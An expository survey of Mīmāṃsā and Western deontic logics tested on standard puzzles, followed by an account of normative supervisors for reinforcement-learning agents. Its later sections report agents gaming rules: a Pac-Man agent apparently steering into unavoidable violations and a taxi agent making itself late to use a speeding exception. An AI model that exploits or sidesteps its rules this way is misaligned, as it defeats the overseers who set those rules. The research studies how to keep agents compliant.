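The problem is more serious than they suggest, because once free choice is added, we can no longer say both that starving people may eat meat and that they must not kill. If killing is forbidden to starving people, then so is both eating meat and killing someone, since doing both involves killing, and P2 gives a contradiction. Piazza and Sabatini guard against a similar problem in their default logic. In their example, you may work, relax or not pay the bill, but you ought to pay the bill, and unrestricted free choice would permit you not to pay. A comparable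 restriction in the Mīmāṃsā logic would have to exclude forbidden acts as well as impossible ones.

Ross's puzzle was originally about obligation. In SDL, if you ought to post a letter, it follows that you ought to post it or burn it. In the version for permission, if someone may eat meat when starving, it follows that they may eat meat or murder someone. The Mīmāṃsā logic does not allow this inference. Otherwise, if starving people may eat meat, P1 would require a general ban on "eating meat or singing", and the axioms for obligation and prohibition would turn this into a general ban on singing.

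*Navigating Permission and Exceptions* (Dik and Pichler 2025) nevertheless presents a logic with quantifiers that keeps the rule that whatever follows from a permitted act is permitted. The paper also treats permissions as exceptions, so it cannot combine that rule with P1 and the axioms for bans as stated here.

### The privacy act and the poor Brahmin

The privacy act is an invented statute with three provisions. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order. Someone who collects it illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. In SDL, the general prohibition contradicts the permission as soon as a court issues an order. The Mīmāṃsā version is consistent:

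- F(personal/⊤) and P(personal/order)
- O(destroy/personal)
- F(medical/⊤), and P(personal/X) → P(medical/X) for every condition X

Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi acknowledge that the solution comes from attaching conditions to the norms, so it does not depend on the preference for abstaining. Their second line is also too broad because it applies to anyone who collects personal information, even with a court order, yet their model counts authorised collection without destruction as compliant. The condition should be "personal and no order".

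The example of the poor Brahmin comes from Vijñāneśvara. A Brahmin may not take up the work of a warrior, merchant or servant. In distress, he may work as a warrior or merchant. As a merchant, he still may not sell sesame, but he may trade it for grain if he has no grain for his rituals. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi give a model with six worlds in which all these norms hold without contradiction.

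Every person in that model is a Brahmin, which matters because of P1. If a distressed Brahmin may trade, P1 requires an unconditional ban on trade. When only Brahmins exist, a ban for Brahmins is enough. If we add a merchant by birth, trade has to be banned in general, although it is the merchant's proper occupation. The ban does not carry over to the condition "merchant", so there is no contradiction, but the texts contain no such ban. The weaker principle, that each permission is an exception to some more general ban, would avoid this problem.

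The norms for the Brahmin are also incompatible with free choice:

1. A Brahmin in distress may trade.
2. Selling sesame is a way of trading, so by P4 and free choice, a Brahmin in distress may sell sesame.
3. A Brahmin in distress who has become a merchant may not sell sesame.
4. By P5, every Brahmin in distress has become a merchant.
5. The conditions in lines 2 and 3 are therefore equivalent, and P2 gives a contradiction.

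The published logic deals with each puzzle separately, but nobody can use its solution for free choice in the case of the Brahmin.

### An exception to an exception

In Vijñāneśvara's example, each new rule concerns a narrower act: trading, selling sesame, trading sesame for grain. Many real rules keep the same act and narrow the condition instead. Freschi herself mentions a building where people may smoke in one area, but not if a child is present. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi do not test their axioms on such a case. The following test is a new one:

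1. F(smoke/⊤). Smoking is forbidden in general.
2. P(smoke/area). It is permitted in the smoking area.
3. F(smoke/area ∧ child). It is forbidden in the smoking area when a child is present.
4. By P5, lines 2 and 3 give □(area → (area ∧ child)). A child is present whenever anyone is in the smoking area.
5. "Area" and "area ∧ child" are now equivalent, so line 3 gives F(smoke/area), which contradicts line 2 by P2.

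The same happens with any act that is banned in general, permitted in an emergency and banned again under a further condition. P5 requires every emergency to meet that further condition, so we cannot state the exception to the exception. We could redescribe the act and forbid "smoking near a child" in the smoking area. That works in the basic logic but fails once we add free choice, for the same reason as in the sesame case.

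P5 overgeneralises from its sources. The passages on trade show that a permission is an exception to some more general ban, but not that every ban on the act is more general than the permission.

Governatori and colleagues avoid the problem by using rules that other rules can override. In their example, one rule forbids people to use their cars on weekends when air pollution is high, and a higher-ranked rule permits it in an emergency. If we add a third rule that forbids drunk people to drive even in an emergency, and rank it highest, then only sober drivers may drive in an emergency. Nothing follows about emergencies in general, because a stronger rule can override the permission. The time needed to compute the conclusions grows linearly with the size of the rulebook. But someone has to rank the rules, and although the system can rank one permission above another, it cannot express that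 abstaining from a permitted act is better than doing it.

### Rules that rank people

Many of the source rules rank people by class and sex. According to Vijñāneśvara, someone who has gone hungry for three days may steal food, but not from a Brahmin. Under another rule, a man may take a second wife if his first is infertile. Medhātithi considers it wrong for a widow to starve herself to death, but worse for her to seek union with another man. One can object that a logic drawn from such rules has no place in modern law or software.

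One reply is that class and sex appear only in the conditions and acts that people put into the formulas, not in the axioms. *Disambiguating Permission*, a poster by Dik, Ciabattoni and Freschi, describes the metarules as meant for any text containing norms. It also proposes adding "rather-so" permissions, for encouraged acts, and neutral permissions, to help AI agents choose the better action. Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues (2025) have since worked on explicit allowances for agents.

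Dik and Markovich apply the proposal to Hungarian child custody cases. A judge may usually give custody to either parent. A parent's long working hours make giving that parent custody a better-not permission, while support for the child's contact with the other parent makes it a rather-so permission. Ethnicity must not count either way, so it yields a neutral permission. The judge gives each property a weight from 1 to 100, which counts for or against the parent. In one case, a parent had moved abroad with the child without the other parent's consent. The first court gave custody to the parent who had stayed, but the appeal court found that the first court had given the move too much weight and reversed the decision.

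This shows that only part of the idea works without the original rules. Dik and Markovich build on SDL, where an act is permitted whenever it is not forbidden. They keep the preference for abstaining but drop the requirement that a permission be an exception to a ban. Their logic also does not exclude prejudice. In another of their cases, the judge's reasons include the claim that a three-year-old primarily needs its mother, and the logic would process this like any other weighted property.

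The preference for abstaining also favors a particular moral view. The hungry thief may take only enough for one meal, and Freschi points out that someone who steals one meal every three days might eventually starve while obeying the rules. She concludes that the prohibition of violence does not create a duty to avoid starvation. A better-not permission fits this view because it treats taking food in desperation as a concession. It would be the wrong operator for a rule that entitles hungry people to a meal.

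## Mīmāṃsā and Western deontic logics on the same puzzles

Western logicians test deontic logics on standard puzzles, which are short lists of norms that make sense in English but lead to contradictions or absurd duties in many systems. Van Berkel and colleagues tested the logics they had built for Prabhākara, Kumārila and Maṇḍana on six of these puzzles. Three concern conditional norms, and three concern the logical properties of the operators. None involves a desire, so Kumārila's operator for elective sacrifices is not used, and his logic gives the same results as Prabhākara's. They concluded that this shared logic solves most of the puzzles, and that Maṇḍana's solves all of them if we formalise the sentences as a Mīmāṃsā author would. Several of these results look weaker once we work through the formulas.

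### Chisholm's neighbours

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published this puzzle in 1963:

1. You ought to go to help your neighbours.
2. If you go, you ought to tell them you are coming.
3. If you do not go, you ought not to tell them you are coming.
4. You do not go.

This puzzle has the same structure as the earlier example of the broken promise and the apology, and SDL fails on it in the same way. In Prabhākara's logic, the norms become O(go/⊤), O(tell/go) and O(¬tell/¬go). Their conditions differ, so no axiom makes them conflict. Writing some of them as prohibitions, such as F(¬go/⊤), makes no difference here.

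The trouble comes from the fourth sentence. Van Berkel and colleagues write it as □¬go, because the violation has already happened and worlds without it no longer matter. They report that the four formulas are consistent, but they are not:

1. □¬go. Going is impossible.
2. What is impossible implies everything, so □(go → ¬go).
3. O(go/⊤). This is the first norm.
4. By the first axiom for obligation, O(¬go/⊤).
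5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict the second axiom.

Writing ¬go as a fact about one world, and keeping other worlds in which you go, solves the problem. Four worlds, one for each combination of going and telling, are then enough to make all the sentences true. The logic can therefore describe someone who is breaking a duty, but not someone who can no longer keep it.

It also doesn't determine what this person should do now. Two rules could turn conditional duties into unconditional ones. Factual detachment goes from O(¬tell/¬go) and the fact that the person does not go to O(¬tell/⊤). Deontic detachment goes from O(tell/go) and O(go/⊤) to O(tell/⊤). Together they produce a contradiction, and the logic includes neither.

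The reasons for rejecting both kinds of detachment come from Mīmāṃsā. Deontic detachment would get the order of a ritual wrong. From "offer to Agni once you have offered to Soma" and "offer to Soma after having milked the cow", it would derive a duty to offer to Agni after milking the cow, with no mention of Soma. Factual detachment would give anyone who wants to kill an unconditional duty to perform the Śyena, which Prabhākara and Kumārila did not accept. These are good reasons for an interpreter of the Vedas, but a machine that has to act needs another program to check which conditions hold and select the duties that apply.

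Maṇḍana's logic needs a different formalisation because it counts an act in a norm's condition as already performed. The second norm would then tell people to announce their visit after arriving, so the team treats going and telling as one joint act. "If you go, you ought to tell them" can be an obligation, meaning that going and telling together reduce bad karma, or a prohibition, meaning that going without telling adds to it. Each of the three norms can be read in either way, which gives eight readings of the puzzle, four of them consistent.

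If the first norm is an obligation, the second must be one too, and if the first is a prohibition, the third must be a prohibition too. For example, if staying at home always brings bad karma, then staying at home silently does too, so staying at home silently cannot be obligatory.

But the same reasoning makes the consistent readings less useful. Under that prohibition, staying at home brings bad karma whether or not you tell the neighbours. As long as you could do either and neither reliably reduces bad karma, the logic forbids both, so the third sentence can't serve its purpose of showing which is better. Gentle murder has the same problem, because a gentle killing brings bad karma just as a brutal one does, and the logic doesn't represent amounts of bad karma.

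### The considerate assassin

Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot devised a puzzle in 1996 with three norms: you should not kill the witness; if you do kill the witness, you should offer him a cigarette; and you should not offer cigarettes. The first two are compatible, since the second applies only after a breach of the first. The third is an unrelated rule that conflicts with the second, and Prakken and Sergot think a good logic should derive a contradiction unless someone marks the second as an exception to the third.

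Prabhākara's logic finds no conflict on any reading, because the conditions differ, as they do in the Śyena case.

In Maṇḍana's logic, whether the norms are consistent depends on which of them are prohibitions. Three of the four readings of the first two norms are consistent. Adding the third norm, as an obligation or a prohibition, gives six combinations, five of them inconsistent, as Prakken and Sergot want. The only consistent combination treats all three norms as prohibitions, which is arguably the most natural reading for a Mīmāṃsā author. The team says that killing calls for a prohibition, which forces the second norm to be one as well, and a ban on cigarettes also looks like a prohibition. The claim that Maṇḍana's logic solves every puzzle in the Mīmāṃsā spirit is therefore doubtful in this case.

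### Ross's letter and the robbed man

In Prabhākara's logic, as in SDL, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, a puzzle Alf Ross raised in 1944. Mailing implies mailing or burning, so O(mail ∨ burn/⊤) follows from O(mail/⊤) by the first axiom. The proviso the team added to that axiom in 2023 doesn't block this inference, because "mail or burn" is not necessarily true. The usual defence is that the extra duty does no harm, since someone who burns the letter has still failed to mail it.

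Maṇḍana's logic blocks the inference. In it, an obligatory act is one that suffices to reduce bad karma, and mailing the letter may suffice where "mailing or burning" it does not. But it allows an equally odd inference in the other direction. If mailing the letter always reduces bad karma, so does mailing it while singing. You therefore ought to mail the letter and sing, provided you can do both and the combination does not always add bad karma. This is about as harmless as Ross's conclusion, because someone who mails the letter silently gets the same benefit.

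The Good Samaritan puzzle, which Arthur Prior published in 1958, is more serious. You ought to help a person who has been robbed. Helping them implies that there was a robbery, so in SDL there ought to be a robbery. Van Berkel and colleagues write the duty as O(help/robbed), from which the unconditional duty O(robbed/⊤) does not follow. The first axiom still yields O(robbed/robbed), "given a robbery, there ought to be a robbery", which is strange but does not imply that anyone ought to commit one.

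Prior's original version starts from a ban on robbery. The team describes it but does not test it on Prabhākara's logic, where the unwanted conclusion follows:

1. F(robbed/⊤). Robbery is forbidden.
2. □(help → robbed). Nobody can help a robbed person without a robbery.
3. An act is forbidden if it necessarily involves a forbidden one, so F(help/⊤).

Line 3 is compatible with O(help/robbed), because the conditions differ. But in Mīmāṃsā a prohibition carries a sanction, and the team counts F(φ/ψ) as broken whenever φ and ψ are both true, so everyone who helps a robbed person breaks a prohibition. If a prohibition were only an obligation to abstain, we could take line 3 to mean only that nobody would need such help in an ideal world.

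In Maṇḍana's logic, the ban on robbery contradicts the duty to help when that duty is written as an obligation. If robbery always brings bad karma, then robbery together with help does too, so the joint act cannot be obligatory. The team misses this because it checks the two norms separately. The underlying problem is that neither logic records who performs each act, so the robber's bad karma also counts against the helper.

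### Compatible duties combine

In John Horty's 1994 puzzle of alternative service, you should fight in the army or perform alternative service, and you should not fight. The desired conclusion is that you should perform alternative service. The 2021 logics of van Berkel and colleagues could not derive it because they had no way to combine two duties into one.

In 2022 the team added a principle it had recently found in the texts. Jaimini's *Mīmāṃsā Sūtra* says of a new cloth prescribed for a ritual that it is additional "because it has a different purpose". Mīmāṃsā authors called such an accumulation of duties *samuccaya*. The team compares it to brushing your teeth and flossing them, which have different immediate results, so you do both. The axiom is:

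(◇(φ ∧ θ) ∧ O(φ/⊤) ∧ O(θ/⊤)) → O(φ ∧ θ/⊤)

If φ and θ are possible together and both are unconditionally obligatory, then doing both is obligatory. The axiom does not cover elective sacrifices, since two that serve the same purpose are no better than one, nor prohibitions, since the principle concerns the results of prescribed acts. For alternative service it works as follows:

1. O(fight ∨ serve/⊤) and O(¬fight/⊤).
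2. It is possible to obey both, so O((fight ∨ serve) ∧ ¬fight/⊤).
3. Obeying both implies serving, so by the first axiom O(serve/⊤).

If we write the second norm as F(fight/⊤), step 2 fails and the conclusion no longer follows. In SDL the two versions are the same formula, so this problem cannot arise. Van Berkel and colleagues admit that a prohibition is the better reading of "you should not fight", because no reward seems to follow from obeying it. Maṇḍana's logic, by contrast, gives the desired result only if both norms are prohibitions, and the other three readings are inconsistent. Anyone formalising this law must therefore read it differently for each logic.

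The axiom is also broader than its source, which applies only to commands with different purposes. If we formalize the rice and barley commands as unconditional duties, and both grains can be used together, the axiom makes using both obligatory instead of leaving a choice between them.

The new axiom exposes conflicts among three or more duties. A delivery robot, for example, might have three unconditional errands and enough charge for any two. No two errands exclude each other, so the 2021 logic yields no contradiction. With the new axiom, the first two errands combine into one duty, which excludes the third, and the second axiom then yields a contradiction. The specificity calculus compares commands two at a time, so it would accept each errand separately and not detect the conflict.

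### Ranking worlds from best to worst

One Western family of deontic logics is based on a ranking of possible worlds. Bengt Hansson and David Lewis introduced the approach around 1970, and Lennart Åqvist developed the systems now called E, F and G. The central definition, as given in Parent and Benzmüller's *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (2023), is that O(ψ/φ) is true if ψ holds in all the best worlds where φ holds.

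For Chisholm's puzzle, we can rank the worlds where you go and tell the neighbours first, those where you do neither second, and the rest last. Then you go in the best worlds overall, you tell them in the best worlds where you go, and you keep quiet in the best worlds where you stay at home. The ranking gives the second-best course, which Maṇḍana's logic could not identify. Here too, we must treat staying at home as a fact about one world. In these systems whatever is necessary is also obligatory, so □¬go would contradict the duty to go in F and G.

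Of the three systems, E assumes nothing about the ranking. F requires every possible situation to have best worlds, so obligations in that situation cannot conflict. G also requires the ranking to be transitive and any two worlds to be comparable, which lets many general duties carry over to special situations. For example, if you ought to help your neighbours and you may wear a hat, you ought to help them when wearing a hat. This rule, called rational monotony, applies only if the special circumstance is itself permitted, so it does not carry a duty over to a situation created by breaking a norm.

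All three systems also contain the axiom O(φ/φ), which implies that you ought to kill, given that you kill. This means only that the best worlds in which you kill are worlds in which you kill. Mīmāṃsā authors would object that the axiom conveys nothing new. The axiom also conflicts with the team's later axiom that people must be able to break a command, because it makes O(⊤/⊤) true, and no one can make a tautology false.

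According to *Dyadic obligations* (2024), logicians valued this semantics early on because it handles contrary-to-duty norms and defeasible norms together. In the assassin puzzle, this is a drawback because the cigarette rule creates no inconsistency. All three norms are true if we rank worlds with neither killing nor cigarettes first, worlds with both second, and the others last. The rule creates no inconsistency in Prabhākara's logic either.

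### Rules that produce duties from facts

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, treats norms as neither true nor false. A norm is a pair (a, x), meaning that given a, it ought to be that x. *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (2023) describes each logic in the family as a "transformation engine" that converts conditions into obligations. When the facts meet a norm's condition, the obligation follows. Unlike Prabhākara's logic, input/output logic is designed for this step, called factual detachment.

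*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen 2025) illustrates this with three norms about parking. If you park, you ought to get a ticket or a fine; if you get a ticket, you ought to pay; and if you get a fine, you ought to pay. Given the input that you park, the simplest operator yields only "a ticket or a fine", because neither a ticket nor a fine is certain. A second operator allows reasoning by cases, a third allows outputs to be reused as inputs, and a fourth allows both. Only the fourth yields the conclusion that you ought to pay.

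Chisholm's norms become (⊤, help), (help, tell) and (¬help, ¬tell), with ¬help as the input. When outputs are reused as inputs, the duty to help contradicts the fact that you don't help. Constrained output avoids this by keeping as many norms as possible while the result stays consistent with the facts. Here it removes the duty to help and keeps the other two norms, so the output is that you ought not to tell. Steen's open-source prover, rio, confirms this result. The drawback is that the violated duty disappears from the output, even though it is in principle still in force.

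There are often several ways to drop a norm, and the prover can then reason credulously, as Piazza and Sabatini's default logic does, or sceptically, accepting only what all the resulting sets have in common. For the delivery robot there are three sets, each with two errands, and the sceptical output is a duty to do at least two of the three. None of the Mīmāṃsā logics derives this sensible instruction. In the assassin puzzle, unconstrained output reveals the conflict because it contains both the duty to offer a cigarette and the duty not to.

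Steen also tried the method on a legal dispute. In May 2020 the German Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a ruling of the European Court of Justice on bond purchases by the European Central Bank. Steen encoded the case as nine norms, and without constraints they produced a contradiction. Constrained output found three maximal sets of norms. One fits the European court's view. The other two fit the German court's view, one with the general duty to follow European rulings and one without it. The prover locates the norms on which the courts disagree, but it cannot determine which court was right. It can also use a ranking of the norms if someone supplies one.

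With this way of handling conflicts, the prover has to examine every subset of the norms in the worst case, which means more than a million subsets for twenty norms. For twenty commands, the specificity calculus makes at most 400 pairwise comparisons per test.

### The three approaches compared

| | Mīmāṃsā logics | Preference-based logics | Input/output logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Contradiction if the conditions are equivalent, otherwise often unnoticed; the specificity calculus turns a tie into a choice | Ruled out in F and G | Constrained output drops as few norms as possible |
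| Violations | A separate duty for the new situation, but no step from there to an unconditional duty | The best of the worlds with the violation | The violated norm drops out and the others still apply |
| Exceptions | The more specific command prevails in the specificity calculus | Part of the ranking of worlds | A ranking of norms, which somebody must supply |
| Permission | A separate operator for exceptions that are better not used | Whatever is not forbidden | Steen's prover derives only obligations |
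| From general to special | Not in the basic logics; in the specificity calculus, unless a more specific command conflicts | In G, if the special circumstance is permitted | Automatic, unless constraints remove the norm |
| Provers | Proof-search methods for the basic logic, the 2021 logics and the specificity calculus | An encoding in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and a calculus for E | rio, and sequent calculi for unconstrained output |

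The Mīmāṃsā column combines features of several separate systems. The specificity calculus has no permissions, the logic of permissions has no specificity rule, and Maṇḍana's logic uses a different language from both. A designer who wants exceptions, better-not permissions and combined duties in one rulebook would first have to join these systems and prove that the result is consistent. Mahler left proof methods for both permission and the combining axiom to future research.

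The Mīmāṃsā calculi test whether a proposed duty follows, so someone has to propose the duty first. Steen's prover can instead produce a few formulas from which all the obligations in a new situation follow. Steen points out that an agent limited to testing would have to guess which duties might apply and could miss an important one.

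## Software agents that check norms before they act

The logics compared so far determine which duties follow from a list of norms. To make a machine obey those duties, someone has to connect the logic to whatever selects the machine's actions. Agata Ciabattoni did this in 2021 with three computer scientists, Neufeld, Bartocci and Guido Governatori. Their paper, *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes a program that checks each move of a game-playing agent against a list of norms before the agent makes it. The program uses defeasible deontic logic, a Western system that Governatori helped to develop.

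### A filter in front of the agent

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the version used here, the agent learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward it can expect from taking action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

Designers can add a punishment for bad actions during training, but this does not guarantee good behaviour. It is also hard to tell afterwards why the agent avoids an action, and each change to the rules requires new training. The supervisor leaves the trained agent alone and intervenes at every move:

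1. The agent passes on its current state and the actions open to it.
2. A translator turns the state into facts and the norms into rules.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions. If an action is obligatory, it keeps only that one.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate among those left.

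### Defeasible deontic logic in three rules

The logic has strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeasible rules, which hold unless something stronger opposes them. It also has defeaters, which can block a conclusion but never establish one. Suppose a cleaning robot has these three rules:

- r₁: night ⇒ O(¬vacuum). At night, do not vacuum.
- r₂: spill ⇝ vacuum. A spill blocks the ban on vacuuming. This is a defeater.
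- r₃: glass ⇒ O(vacuum). If there is broken glass, vacuum. This rule ranks above r₁.

To prove an obligation, the prover needs a strict or defeasible rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. It then checks every rule that supports the opposite conclusion. Each of these must either fail to apply or be overridden by a higher-ranked rule that supports the obligation.

On an ordinary night only r₁ applies, so vacuuming is forbidden. If there is a spill, r₂ blocks the ban, so the robot may vacuum but has no duty to. If there is broken glass, r₃ defeats r₁ and the robot must vacuum. If r₃ were not ranked above r₁, the two rules would block each other and neither obligation would follow. The specificity calculus needs no such ranking when one condition is more specific than the other.

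### From coordinates to a forbidden move

The test agent plays Pac-Man, an arcade game in which a character eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and he can eat them for extra points. The "vegan" rulebook forbids eating ghosts with a single norm, ⇒ O(¬eat). But the agent can only move north, south, east or west, or stop, so the supervisor needs further rules about which moves count as eating a ghost.

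Suppose Pac-Man is at (2, 3) and a scared ghost is at (2, 5):

1. If Pac-Man moves north, he reaches (2, 4). The ghost is one step from there, so it counts as being in range to the north.
2. The vegan norm gives O(¬eat).
3. Another rule says that if a scared ghost is in range to the north and eating it is forbidden, moving north is forbidden. This gives O(¬north).
4. The supervisor removes "north" from the list.

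The rules treat any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost as a violation, even though the ghost might go elsewhere and the move might be harmless. This avoids the difficulty with Maṇḍana's logic, in which an act is forbidden only if it guarantees the bad result. It works here because a ghost moves one cell at a time. A car in a city could not drive at all if it had to avoid every move that could possibly hurt someone.

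The translator generates new rules for each position instead of storing rules for the whole maze. It rarely generated more than 50 per position, and SPINdle processed them in 1.1 milliseconds on average.

### Choosing the lesser evil

When every move is forbidden, the supervisor assumes each action in turn is obligatory and runs the prover again. It scores each action by the number of rules that apply minus the number that are defeated, and forwards the highest-scoring actions.

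This is the only part of the design that draws on Mīmāṃsā. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) credit the idea to Kumārila's principle of economy in a footnote to their longer account, *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*. Under that principle, a norm that conflicts with the fewest others should prevail. Kumārila used it to decide between commands, whereas the supervisor uses it to decide between actions. The score also omits his other grounds for priority, such as the rank of a command's source. If no other rules were involved, an agent that had to break either one rule against injuring people or two parking rules would therefore injure someone. Splitting a rule into two would also double its weight.

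The score does give the supervisor a way to handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule, modelled on the gentle murder paradox, that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must do so while standing still. They tested it on a recorded position with one ghost to the east and another around the corner to the northwest, where no move complied with the rules. The supervisor recommended stopping, because moving east or west would have broken both rules.

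### What happened in the maze

For the 2022 tests, Neufeld and colleagues trained the agent on 250 games and tested most rulebooks over 1,000 games each. The results below are for a policy that had learned to hunt scared ghosts.

| Rulebook | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
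| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| Vegan, and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Vegan, and avoid whole regions around them | 0% | −175.0 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Vegan until the first violation, then anything goes | 91.4% | 1,231.7 | 0.048 / 0.049 |

The vegan rulebook reduced the number of ghosts eaten from about 1,740 to 43 without affecting how often the agent won. Neufeld and colleagues proved that a vegan Pac-Man has no compliant move only when it is in a passage between two ghosts or in a dead end with a ghost at its mouth. An earlier system, which another team had trained to avoid ghosts, ate 0.03 per game. The supervisor did not produce better compliance than that system, so its advantage is that people can read its rules and change them without retraining the agent.

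The supervisor also records each violation. In an early run of 100 vegetarian games, these records showed a gap in the rules. Pac-Man and the blue ghost could enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment. Because the ghost became scared only after Pac-Man had committed to the move, no rule forbade it. A new rule that kept Pac-Man away from such places closed the gap, although a better-trained agent later avoided them without the rule.

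Separating the rules from the learning caused problems under the two most cautious rulebooks. Pac-Man can win without eating power pellets, but his policy did not take the ban on eating them into account. It kept giving the highest rank to a move that the supervisor removed, and the next-ranked move was sometimes to stop. Pac-Man could then stay in place until a ghost ate him. When the ban covered whole regions, he could not reach some of the food, so he could not win.

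Under the last rulebook in the table, Pac-Man broke the vegan norm in 55 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think that the agent learned, from the rewards it collected after a first violation, to get into positions where a violation was unavoidable. This is plausible, but the difference between 55 violations and 43 ghosts is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Pac-Man is a poor test of ethics because, as Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge, the game offers few meaningful norms. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that in such set-ups, conduct counts as moral insofar as it complies with norms that somebody has designated as moral. The experiments measure whether the agent follows the rules it is given, and would have gone the same way if those rules had no moral content.

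### Teaching the norms during training

One remedy for the stuck Pac-Man is to use the supervisor while the agent is still learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld 2022), the prover determines whether an action breaks a norm, and the agent receives a punishment if so. The agent treats avoiding violations and doing its task as separate objectives. Neufeld reports that the method works with several ways of balancing the two objectives, regardless of the size of the punishment.

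The agent can then learn to avoid positions that lead to violations, but it needs retraining when the norms change. Neufeld (2023) compares filtering with training in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* and judges both "effective, albeit flawed" and best used together.

A later system, ordered normative restraining bolts, treats each norm as a separate objective. Its predecessor required people to tune punishments by trial and error, particularly where norms conflicted, and could not guarantee that the best policy would minimise violations, according to Robohub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour*.

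An agent can also learn the norms themselves. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz 2025) describes an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge or drowning in the river. The agent starts without the rule that a drowning person is a reason for a rescue. If it walks past a drowning person, a "moral judge" corrects it and it adds the rule. It can learn in the same way which rule takes priority when it cannot rescue one person without pushing another off the bridge. In the prototype, however, the judge is a rule-based program, so someone still had to write the norms.

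### A robot with a list of allowances

The supervisor lets an agent do anything that no rule forbids. In *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (2025), Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues instead assume that a robot may act only if it has permission. The robot's designer writes a finite list of explicit allowances, and the logic derives further permissions from them.

The system is preference-based, but the designer does not have to rank the possible worlds. One world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every allowance that the other satisfies. An act φ is implicitly permitted given ψ if φ holds in at least one of the best worlds where ψ holds.

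In the case study, a robot at a traffic light has two allowances:

- green → cross
- ((green or orange) and no vehicle from the right) → cross

The light always shows exactly one colour, and it is possible to cross on green when no vehicle is coming from the right. It follows that the robot may cross on green, and that it may cross when the light is not red and no vehicle is coming from the right. It does not follow that the robot may cross on red, or that it may cross on orange when it knows nothing about other vehicles.

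The robot stays put on red only because it relies on what follows in every model, including models with more allowances on the list. When the light is red, the conditions of both allowances are false, so both formulas are true whether or not the robot crosses. If the list contains only these two allowances and crossing on red is physically possible, the robot crosses in some of the best red-light worlds, and the definition makes crossing permitted. A designer who took the two allowances as the complete list and evaluated them in a single model of the junction would get the dangerous answer that the robot may cross on red.

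The logic also has a defeasible prohibition, which applies to an act if permission for it does not follow but permission to omit it does. When the light is red, neither permission follows from the stated assumptions, so crossing is not prohibited. Ciabattoni and colleagues call such acts tacitly permitted and warn that an agent should not act on this status alone.

Deciding whether a formula is valid in this logic is PSPACE-complete. A program can do it with memory that grows moderately with the length of the formula, but every known method can take exponential time. The difficulty comes from the allowances, because a short list of them can force a model to contain exponentially many worlds. Ciabattoni and colleagues translate the problem into quantified Boolean formulas, for which efficient solvers exist. SPINdle's running time grows only in proportion to the size of its rulebook, which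 suits an agent that needs an answer at every step. The traffic-light robot exists only as a set of formulas.

### Advisers who argue

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents *π-NoCCHIO*, a system that replaces the single rulebook with several "avatars", each representing a stakeholder's views on when a norm applies. A judge combines the avatars' arguments into a network showing which arguments attack which, like the one the Vienna team built for the widow-burning debate.

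In Alcaraz's example, an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road beside an almost empty car park. A norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar attacks the norm with the argument that the vehicle is a taxi. The police avatar attacks that argument by replying that there is parking nearby. The norm therefore still applies, and the taxi has broken it.

The judge sends the taxi a signal of −1 for the violation, separate from its reward for the task. The taxi learns one estimate for violations and another for reward. It first narrows its options to those with the fewest expected violations, then takes the most rewarding one. Suppose a customer is waiting by the road near a car park:

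| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the car park at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. If violations were merely deducted from the reward, a large enough fare could buy one.

Alcaraz criticises the supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues for choosing a legal action at each step without regard to where it leads. The agent may then reach a state where every action is illegal, without having learned to predict the violations that would follow from each. Neufeld and colleagues had also named this lack of planning as a weakness. π-NoCCHIO addresses it by judging results during training, so the taxi learns to foresee violations. The avatars are no longer needed after training, which keeps the stakeholders' views private, but nothing then checks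 the taxi's actions against the arguments while it drives.

Alcaraz tested the system on a ten-by-ten grid. After two million learning steps, the taxi scored 77 of a possible 79 points without violating a norm. In a variant where waiting carried no penalty until a passenger was on board, it also broke no norm and earned the maximum score, but by waiting until evening, when it could count as late with a passenger and was therefore allowed to speed. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The exception was meant for drivers who happen to be late, and the taxi made itself late to use it. A better-not permission would not obviously prevent this, since it does not stop an agent from creating the condition for using it.

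### From game agents to language models

Pac-Man has at most five actions, and the program gives the supervisor his exact position. An agent built on a large language model can write any text and operate other software, so nobody can list its possible actions in advance. A supervisor could still check a proposed action, such as sending a particular email, but it would first have to determine what that action counts as under the norms.

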